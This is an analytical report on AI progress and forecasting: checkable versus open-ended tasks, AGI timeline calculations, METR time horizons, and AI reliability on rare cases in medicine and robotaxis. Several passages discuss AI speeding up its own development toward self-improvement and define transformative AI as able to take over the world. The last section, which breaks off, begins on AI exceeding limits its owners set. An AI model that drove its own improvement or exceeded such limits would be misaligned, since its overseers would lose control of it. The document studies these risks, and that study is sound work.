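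It is less clear that the gap is growing. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures work that no program can check. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released only that September.

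An increase of more than sixteenfold in 13 months is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at work that can't be checked automatically. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the increase carried over from training on code and mathematics, because developers can also train models directly on office work and have people or other models grade the results.

This doesn't refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because both kinds of task can improve while the gap between them grows. ARC-AGI-3, whose games have definite goals, went from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November, so the Remote Labor Index has fallen behind it. But if a different checkable test had risen from 80% to 98% while the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, the gap would have shrunk from 77.5 percentage points to 56.7. And once models score 100% on a test, the measured gap can't grow, even if their ability at that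 kind of task keeps improving. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need tests that no model comes close to completing, such as large collections of open problems.

The index also covers only the easier part of open-ended work. A freelance project comes with a client's brief, and another person can judge the finished product. Much freelance work is also familiar, so a high score is not evidence that a model can do something new. A scientist who chooses a research question has no brief and may not know for years whether the choice was good. Developers could try to train this skill on past cases, for example by rewarding a model for picking out the research questions from 1990 that later proved fruitful. They would need a vintage model (one trained only on text up to 1990) to do this properly, since any other model's training data would include how those questions turned out.

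## How far the answer should move timelines

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that forecasts of general AI depend heavily on whether language models can reason generally, which it defined as thinking carefully, step by step, including in unfamiliar situations. Some forecasters were extending past trends and thought AI might do an AI researcher's job by 2027. According to the post, those trends are a poor guide if models can't reason generally, larger models don't fix the problem and tools such as planning software don't make up for it. Developers would then need at least one significant breakthrough to reach general AI, and its timing can't be predicted from trends in computing power.

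The author thought it 65% likely that the existing kind of model, with tools, would improve until it could do original AI research, but admitted that the claim was too vague to bet on at those odds. Some of the best evidence for a limit came from block-stacking puzzles that Kambhampati's group had disguised by renaming everything in them. Earlier models had solved at most 4.3% of the disguised puzzles. When the group tested o1-preview, it solved 52.8% of them and 97.8% of the ordinary ones. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024) raised the estimate from 65% to 80%. o1-preview still scored 45 percentage points lower on the disguised puzzles, so unfamiliarity mattered almost as much as before. But the forecast depended on how well models did on the unfamiliar puzzles, and that score had risen more than tenfold.

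One reader of the first post replied that if language models lack an important ingredient, the main effect is to make the date of general AI more uncertain. The reader added that it could even arrive sooner than the trends suggest, because a smaller system with that ingredient might compete with much larger ones.

Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the missing ingredient. The median wait is then about six and a half years, but there is a 10% chance that it takes less than one year and a 12% chance that it takes more than 20. Reasoning training is an example of a short wait. OpenAI released o1-preview less than three months after the first post appeared, and Chollet now credits reasoning with taking models past the limit he had described. People can argue about whether reasoning training was a breakthrough or a way of using more computing power, but it shows that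 "at least one breakthrough away" need not mean far away.

### An illustrative calculation

How much should the proofs of 2026 change a forecast? The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that someone began the year thinking it 50% likely that language models have a broad ceiling, in the sense that they nearly always fail on problems nobody has solved. (The stricter claim that they always fail needs no calculation, since one proof refutes it.) Suppose also that the proofs had a 2% chance of happening this year if there is such a ceiling and a 20% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a ceiling after the proofs is

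(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 9%

The narrower claim is that models can't invent concepts. The proofs seem to rely on recombination, so they would have been almost as likely if this claim were true (say 15%) as if it were false (say 20%). Belief in the claim then falls only from 50% to 43%.

Suppose general AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 if the ceiling exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The forecast is then the average of the two chances, weighted by the probability of each case.

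| Claim about models | Belief before the proofs | Belief after | General AI by 2030, before | General AI by 2030, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They nearly always fail on unsolved problems | 50% | 9% | 35% | 55% |
| They can't invent concepts | 50% | 43% | 35% | 39% |

The same events therefore move the forecast by either 20 or 4 percentage points, depending on which kind of ceiling the forecaster had in mind. Much of the public argument about the proofs may come from people having different kinds of ceiling in mind.

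The starting point matters too. A sceptic who was 95% sure of the broad ceiling should still be 66% sure of it after the same evidence, and should raise their forecast for 2030 from 12.5% to about 27%. It is reasonable for them to remain sceptical, but not to keep their old forecast. Evidence about ceilings can't raise the forecast above 60%, because the other 40% covers everything else that could cause delay, such as a shortage of chips, new laws or work that is too hard to check.

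The example keeps the 60% fixed, but if AI solved the hardest problems years earlier than experts expected, progress in general may be faster than they thought, and the 60% should rise too. Raising it to 70% would move the forecast in the second row from 39% to 44%, a larger shift than the change in belief about concepts produces. Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice, because the models that proved theorems are often the same ones that did well on software tasks and games. Treating each success as independent will make them overconfident.

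### Does general AI need new concepts?

The 10% in the second row of the table rests on the assumption that a model unable to invent concepts is very unlikely to become general AI. Whether that is right depends mostly on how general AI is defined. If it must do the full range of human cognitive work, including what Einstein did in 1907, then it must be able to invent concepts. If it only has to do what most people can do, it may not need to, since hardly anyone makes a discovery of that kind. An AI that could do every office job but never had an idea like the equivalence principle would still change the economy enormously.

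If a forecaster chooses the less demanding definition and raises the 10% to 40%, the forecast starts at 50% and rises to 51% after the proofs. Conceptual invention then barely affects the forecast date, whatever its scientific interest.

### Whether AI research can remove the limit

Even under the demanding definition, a limited model might help find the method that removes the limit. Much of AI research is checkable, because a program can measure whether a change to the training method produces a better model or whether new code runs faster, and a model can try many changes. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

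Another reader of the 2024 post described how this might happen. Language models become good enough to automate the search for better algorithms, and somebody uses them to find a design much better than the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's models. A model with the new design repeats the search more competently, and the cycle continues until it produces general AI. On this view, it hardly matters whether language models could become general AI themselves.

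A third reader objected that models are bad at searching in a new domain and are better at retrieving ideas than suggesting them. This is a serious difficulty because models may lack the ability they need for the search. The same author's series page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, connects this ability to the fastest scenarios, many of which depend on AI speeding up AI research. AI's ability to do that depends a good deal on general reasoning in new domains.

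How far timelines should move depends largely on what kind of idea is missing. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord asked whether progress in AI mostly requires "hill climbing" (making small changes and keeping those that help) or rare creative ideas. His examples of rare ideas were connectionism, which tries to produce intelligence from networks of simple units, and the view of intelligence as a form of compression. He thought current models might manage the hill climbing but had not yet shown that they could produce the rare ideas.

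Some major advances in AI recombined existing ideas, while at least one may have required a new concept. The transformer, introduced in 2017, consisted largely of existing parts. Translation systems had used its central component, attention, for about three years, and the main novelty was removing most of what surrounded it. Reasoning training likewise combined language models with reinforcement learning, which is decades old. Both recombinations had enormous effects. Connectionism is a better candidate for a conceptual invention, but AI researchers already have it. If the next method resembles the transformer more than it resembles connectionism, a model that can only recombine existing ideas could find it.

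An AI that came up with a new method would still have to test it. Small experiments need little compute, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and training a large one can take months. AI research is therefore slower to check than a Lean proof, though usually much faster than biology.

### What AI now does in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, the parts of the job where conceptual invention would matter most.

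The company's later figures are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Such code is fairly checkable, so checkability alone doesn't explain where the agents are weak.

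METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tested models on parts of the work that are harder to check. It asked them to design new evaluations, as its own staff do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models have therefore improved at a task that has no automatic test.

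METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably caused most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

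If that is right, models with large frequency effects are already helping to build their successors. But the speed-up could come from faster coding and more experiments, without the models contributing new concepts. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning very well. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

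### New paradigms and continual learning

Some sceptics accept that today's methods will keep improving but still expect general AI to need a new paradigm, or basic approach to building AI. In response, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (July 2026) that AI companies are content to scale what they have while it works, but could all turn their researchers to finding a replacement if scaling began to fail.

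In the earlier model of waiting, this would raise the yearly chance of success when it was most needed. If the chance rose from 10% to 25%, the median wait would fall from six and a half years to less than two and a half. The argument gives good reason to expect more effort, but effort doesn't guarantee a result. Physicists have spent decades trying to combine gravity with quantum mechanics and have not agreed on a theory. Investors might also lose patience with AI companies whose models had stopped improving, which would leave less money for the search.

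Continual learning is the most discussed candidate for a missing ingredient. A person who starts a new job keeps learning from it for years. A language model can use what is in its prompt or notes, but its parameters normally stay fixed after release. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. To predict what a learner will do after a million more steps of learning, the model would in effect have to carry out those steps, which a network with fixed parameters has no practical way to do.

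Byrnes's argument covers only training by imitation, but developers have also been training models by reward for some time. Reward training changes the parameters in response to the model's own attempts, and companies choose to stop it before release. Byrnes says he isn't addressing whether developers could turn such training into real continual learning, although he believes they can't. If he is wrong, the obstacle may be largely cost, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again with every new version.

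How fast an AI learns matters as much as whether it keeps learning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical post from November 2025, cites AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind AI that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so by this measure people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. An office assistant that needed thousands of corrections to change a habit would be useless, even if it never stopped learning.

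AlphaStar dates from 2019, though, and it began without any general knowledge. With the better software, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within a session, without changing its parameters and in fewer actions than a typical successful player. This weakens the argument that slow learning in training implies slow learning everywhere. It doesn't show that a model could learn a profession in the same way, because a game is short and a job can involve years of accumulated experience.

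### Time horizons

If general AI needs no breakthrough, a forecaster can try to extend a trend, the best known of which is METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

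The number of months until the horizon reaches a length H is

3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

For a working year of 2,000 hours, this gives about 22 months, or autumn 2028. The older doubling time of seven months would give mid-2030.

Errors in the present horizon have little effect on this calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by about four months at the current pace. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though one possible bias remained untested.

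The trend may not measure the same thing at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the 3-to-30-minute range some time ago, so part of the earlier trend may have overstated progress.

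Tasks inside companies suggest a bigger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on work their own staff gave to models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes.

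Correcting a horizon that is 33 times too long would delay the forecast date by about 18 months if both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate. Naam thinks the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly, which would delay the date far more. But an 80% success rate is a harsh standard for real work. If more than one task in five is impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. OpenAI's agents finished almost half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests that they aren't limited to 12-minute tasks.

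None of these horizons measures conceptual invention. A program that takes a year to write may consist entirely of familiar steps, and a new idea can come suddenly, as Einstein said the idea of a person in free fall came to him. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a related weakness in their forecasting model. They had used time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers, but it is unclear how long a horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

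### What forecasters now expect

Forecasts of general AI differ partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) describes his estimate as provisional. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, which should make his date later. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expects such a system within two to three years.

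The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

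Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He gave the date before most of the year's proofs, but he already knew about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and found it impressive. His range is wide, and he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

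| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | An agent that can do typical people's cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
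| Ord | July 2026 | AI able to take over the world, and science at least twice as fast | Median 2038 |
| *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | November 2025 | AI that learns quickly from little data | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

Legg's and Ord's forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Ord compares a very intelligent AI fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior work requires. A system could therefore meet Legg's definition years before it met Ord's. The forecasting site Metaculus uses another definition. Its main question about general AI requires, among other things, a system that can control a robot to assemble a model car, which neither Legg nor Hassabis asks for.

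The sceptical post is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and one of its arguments has failed. It asked why no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field after trillions of words of output, and suggested that even a million times more data and computing power might not be enough. The Erdős result came about six months later. But even if such results are ten times as likely when the post's view is wrong, this one raises a probability of 0.1% only to about 1%. The post's other arguments include AlphaStar's slow learning and Ord's calculation of the enormous amount of electricity needed to scale reinforcement learning much further. These arguments justify doubt about the next few years, but odds of a thousand to one require near certainty that no new method will get round any of these obstacles, and the post itself says nobody can predict when researchers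 will solve them.

The other extreme is also based on little evidence. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of which isn't public. They had already moved in the same direction this year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters who see their estimates keep moving the same way should probably move further at once, though two or three such changes can easily happen by chance.

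### The missed Riemann forecast

Shortly before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in about 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz points out that many people on the site don't keep their predictions up to date, so a current forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It said afterwards that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

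Forecasters made a large error on a precisely defined question, and this should make anyone less confident in a late median for general AI. But it doesn't follow that general AI will also come nine years early. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best system, working under the best conditions, had to succeed only once, with an expert's help and as many attempts as it needed. General AI has to do the whole range of cognitive work, so its date depends on the last abilities to arrive, which may be the hardest to check.

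Forecasts about whole jobs have often erred in the opposite direction. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that a prediction market had raised the chance of a solution to the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The Riemann proof alone would justify that change only if it were at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Its chance in the second world would therefore have to be about 5% or less. Traders may also have been reacting to the proofs about VP and VNP, which are more closely related to the problem. Mowshowitz thinks the old price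 was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

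## Competence in rare situations where errors are costly

Claude could make any number of failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, because it needed to succeed only once and Lean could confirm the result. A doctor or driver in an emergency usually gets one attempt, and often nobody can check the decision before it takes effect. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts can be useful in the search for a proof, but one that is right four times out of five may be too dangerous for an emergency. (Whether a model's intentions stay good in such cases is a separate question.)

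A model can produce several answers within seconds, but extra answers may not help without a way to check them. Suppose that in a rare case it gives the right answer 40% of the time and a more familiar wrong answer 60% of the time. If it answers five times and goes with the majority, its chance of being right falls from 40% to 32%. Voting corrects random errors, but a frequency effect pushes every attempt towards the same common answer. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean would identify the correct attempts even when they were in the minority.

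### How rare errors can do most of the harm

Even a modest frequency effect can matter a great deal if errors in rare cases cause large losses. Suppose a model handles a million cases, of which 1,000 are rare, and an error causes a loss of 1 unit in a common case and 1,000 units in a rare one.

| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 80% |
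| Errors | 9,990 | 200 |
| Share of all errors | 98% | 2% |
| Harm | 9,990 units | 200,000 units |
| Share of all harm | 5% | 95% |

Raising accuracy on rare cases to 99% would prevent less than 2% of errors but about 90% of the harm. Halving the errors in common cases would prevent far more errors but only about 2% of the harm.

An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem. The model's overall accuracy is 98.98%, almost the same as its accuracy on common cases, and a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about one rare case. Testers have to collect rare cases deliberately, which requires knowing what to look for.

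The result depends heavily on how much harm each error is assumed to do. If an error in a rare case did only ten times as much harm as one in a common case, rare cases would account for 17% of the total harm, and they would account for half of it if the ratio were about 50. So anyone who wants to know whether a frequency effect matters in a particular job has to estimate how much harm the errors do.

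### Right once and right every time

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of how consistently models answer easy questions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar questions. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

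The five best models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, and the best of the five passed 92.4%. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that none of the 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on every repetition.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 61% of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. Users may therefore be able to learn which kinds of question to avoid. Questions with pictures are one such kind, since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

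This test measures how reliable models are, but Kelly and colleagues didn't compare common questions with rare ones, and counting mugs is an ordinary task. The scores also understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. But the test does show why a high score on single attempts isn't enough for work in which every attempt matters.

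### Rare diseases

Medicine offers a more direct comparison, because doctors know roughly how common each disease is. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis. COPD is a lung disease that affects about 380 million people, while relapsing polychondritis is a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model first received the patient's history and ranked three possible diagnoses. It then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

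On COPD, accuracy stayed between 82% and 93% throughout. On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% once it had the test results, and Doubao 1.5's rose from 36% to 79%. Even with all the information, these two models made more mistakes on the rare disease than on COPD.

A good doctor would also show some of the initial gap, because a common disease really is more likely, whereas the popularity of an answer was irrelevant in the cipher tests. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with a common illness for each patient with the rare one, and a certain finding is 20 times as likely in the rare disease as in the common one. By Bayes' rule, one such finding raises the probability of the rare disease to only 2%. A second independent finding of the same strength raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. Half the patients in the study had the rare disease, so a model that began with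 realistic odds would look worse than it should.

The more worrying error is to keep the common diagnosis when the evidence counts against it. Wang and colleagues identified five types of error, including "frequency-based matching bias", in which a model identifies clues to a rare disease but still chooses a common one. But on the rare disease, the main problems were that models missed distinctive features or failed to use findings that ruled out other diseases.

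The study included only one disease in each group, so it can't separate rarity from difficulty. Relapsing polychondritis affects several organs at once, so it would probably be harder to recognise even if it were common. The models also date from early 2025, and Wang and colleagues didn't give the same cases to physicians.

Other studies also found that models diagnose rare diseases poorly, but they provide less evidence about the effect of frequency. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* The models diagnosed between 16% and 39% of the cases correctly, and newer generations did up to 2.3 times as well as older ones. The study had no common diseases for comparison, and television writers choose cases that are hard to diagnose. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) used real patients'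 notes and also found that models did very poorly on rare diseases, although earlier studies had reported better results.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that language models were still less accurate than traditional software at diagnosing rare diseases. Such software typically compares a patient's symptoms with a database of diseases, so a disease has to be in the database but doesn't have to be well known. A hospital could therefore use a language model to read the notes and the older software to match symptoms to diseases, much like having a model write a program to solve a puzzle that it can't solve directly.

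Rare diseases are also fairly common as a group. *MIMIC-RD* reports that about 1 in 10 Americans has one. If 1 in 10 cases in the earlier example were rare and the accuracies stayed the same, rare cases would produce 69% of all errors, even before weighting errors by the harm they cause. The actual share of medical visits that concern a rare disease is probably lower than 1 in 10. In other fields too, each type of unusual event may almost never happen while some unusual event happens every week.

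### Robotaxis on ordinary and unusual roads

Driving has far better data on outcomes. Waymo runs robotaxis without a human driver in 15 American cities. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about 3 crashes instead of about 58. The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

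A record this good is still weak evidence about very rare events. If a certain kind of disaster has not happened in 271 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles, a distance that a large fleet covers in a few months.

Waymo's cars have had more trouble in situations where the usual rules of the road don't apply. California barred them from its freeways starting 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles to correct how they respond to closed freeway lanes and police hand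 signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that the company spoke of "unusual circumstances" and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with an earlier recall, after cars had driven past signs that closed the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that federal regulators are also asking whether a 2025 update stopped the cars from passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed the update. That alone doesn't prove that the update failed, since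 regulators opened the inquiry almost a year after the installation, and a growing fleet meets more buses.

These incidents fit the idea that a system can be excellent on average and poor in unusual cases, but they don't show that rarity in the training data caused the errors. Waymo's driving software isn't a chatbot, and outsiders can't count how often closed lanes or school buses appeared in its training data. Stopped school buses are common in American cities, so rarity probably doesn't explain that failure. The closed-lane errors caused no reported injuries, so they haven't yet done anything like 1,000 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, though they easily could have with road workers in the lane.

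### Recognising that a case is unusual

A system that performs badly in unusual cases can still be safe if it recognises them and asks for help. Robotaxi companies rely on this. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains that Waymo's cars contact remote staff in ambiguous situations and can reject their advice. The staff don't watch the cars for signs of trouble.

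*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help from remote staff. That figure would help outsiders judge how much of the safety record depends on people. Human help can also be wrong. A Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the company had told Markey that its cars can reject such suggestions.

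Asking a person for help works well only if unusual events don't affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, so some cars waited and added to the congestion.

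A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Ten assistants can answer 600 requests an hour, and only 100 arrive. In a power cut, each car might meet a dark signal every five minutes and request help at about one in ten of them. The assistants would then receive 1,200 requests an hour, and the queue would grow by 600 an hour. The overload occurs because the cars detect that something is unusual and request help.

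Companies also design their cars to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. This is sensible for one car but may not be for hundreds at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, and that it may be hard to clear such a jam with an approach that treats each car as independent.

A language model's stated confidence can warn users that an answer may be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But good calibration on average can hide bad calibration in rare cases. If the model in the table gave every answer with 99% confidence, it would look almost perfectly calibrated, because 98.98% of its answers are right. In rare cases, it would be wrong 20 times as often as that confidence implies.

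Even an imperfect warning would be valuable. Suppose the same model flags 90% of the rare cases and mistakenly flags 1% of the common ones, and a person who takes over gets 95% of the flagged rare cases right. Errors in rare cases then fall from 200 to 65, which removes about two thirds of the harm they cause. But the person has to review almost 11,000 cases, only about 8% of them rare, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop paying attention.

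o1-preview reasoned for longer on the rare versions of only some tasks, so the length of a model's reasoning could be at best a partial warning sign. GPT-4.5's praise for its own sliding-puzzle solution and Claude's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis show that a model can be very confident when its training is a poor guide. But these are single examples, and measuring calibration properly would require many rare cases with known answers.

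### Human performance and practice

People are also bad at rare cases, so a model should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide. Patients with a rare disease wait five years on average for a firm diagnosis, according to *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models*, which adds that clinicians experienced with common conditions often lack proficiency with rare ones. Some of the delay comes from waiting for specialists and tests. But a model that recognised the disease at the first visit in even a third of cases could save many patients years, provided its wrong suggestions didn't send too many others for needless tests.

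Airline pilots handle some rare emergencies well and others badly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled a plane that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. Earlier that year, a US Airways crew lost both engines to a flock of geese soon after take-off and landed safely on the Hudson River, although their training had not covered losing both engines at such a low altitude.

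A system can be worse than people in emergencies and still save lives overall. Suppose rare emergencies cause 1% of the serious injuries in human driving, and robotaxis prevent 95% of the rest. Robotaxis would then have to cause about 95 times as many injuries in emergencies as human drivers do to lose their overall advantage. This is a strong argument for using such systems where common accidents do most of the damage. It is weaker where one event could do enormous damage, because thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, which human drivers rarely do.

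Pilots practise engine failures in simulators because they rarely experience them in flight, and developers can use simulation to give AI similar practice with rare events. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that lets engineers create a driving scene from a written description. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an encounter with an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Engineers can therefore have the driving system practise situations the fleet has never met as often as they like. Synthetic patient records could similarly give medical AI more practice with rare diseases.

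But engineers can describe only the events they think of. Varying scenes at random may cover some of the others, but the simulator was itself trained on videos, so it may be least realistic for events that few videos show. In an event nobody foresaw, the car has to rely on general skills, such as slowing down for anything it doesn't recognise. Practice with elephants may improve those skills a little or a lot.

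The San Francisco power cut was foreseeable, and Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals. The problem was the queue for human help, which a simulation of one car at one junction would not have revealed. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake. A convincing test would have to include the whole fleet, the remote staff, the phone network and the emergency services, since an earthquake could disrupt all of them at once.

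## Whether trained good conduct holds in circumstances without precedent

Most research on frequency effects is about ability, but ability and good conduct may not carry over to new situations equally well. Good conduct here means respecting the limits people set, being honest with them and not harming others. A robotaxi could drive flawlessly and still fail in its conduct by going somewhere its owner had put off limits. Entering a closed lane by mistake would instead be a failure of driving ability. Developers teach good conduct mostly through safety training, in which a model learns from examples of good behaviour or receives rewards for it.

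### Four combinations

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's payments, and a banking crisis unlike any in its training data freezes the company's money.

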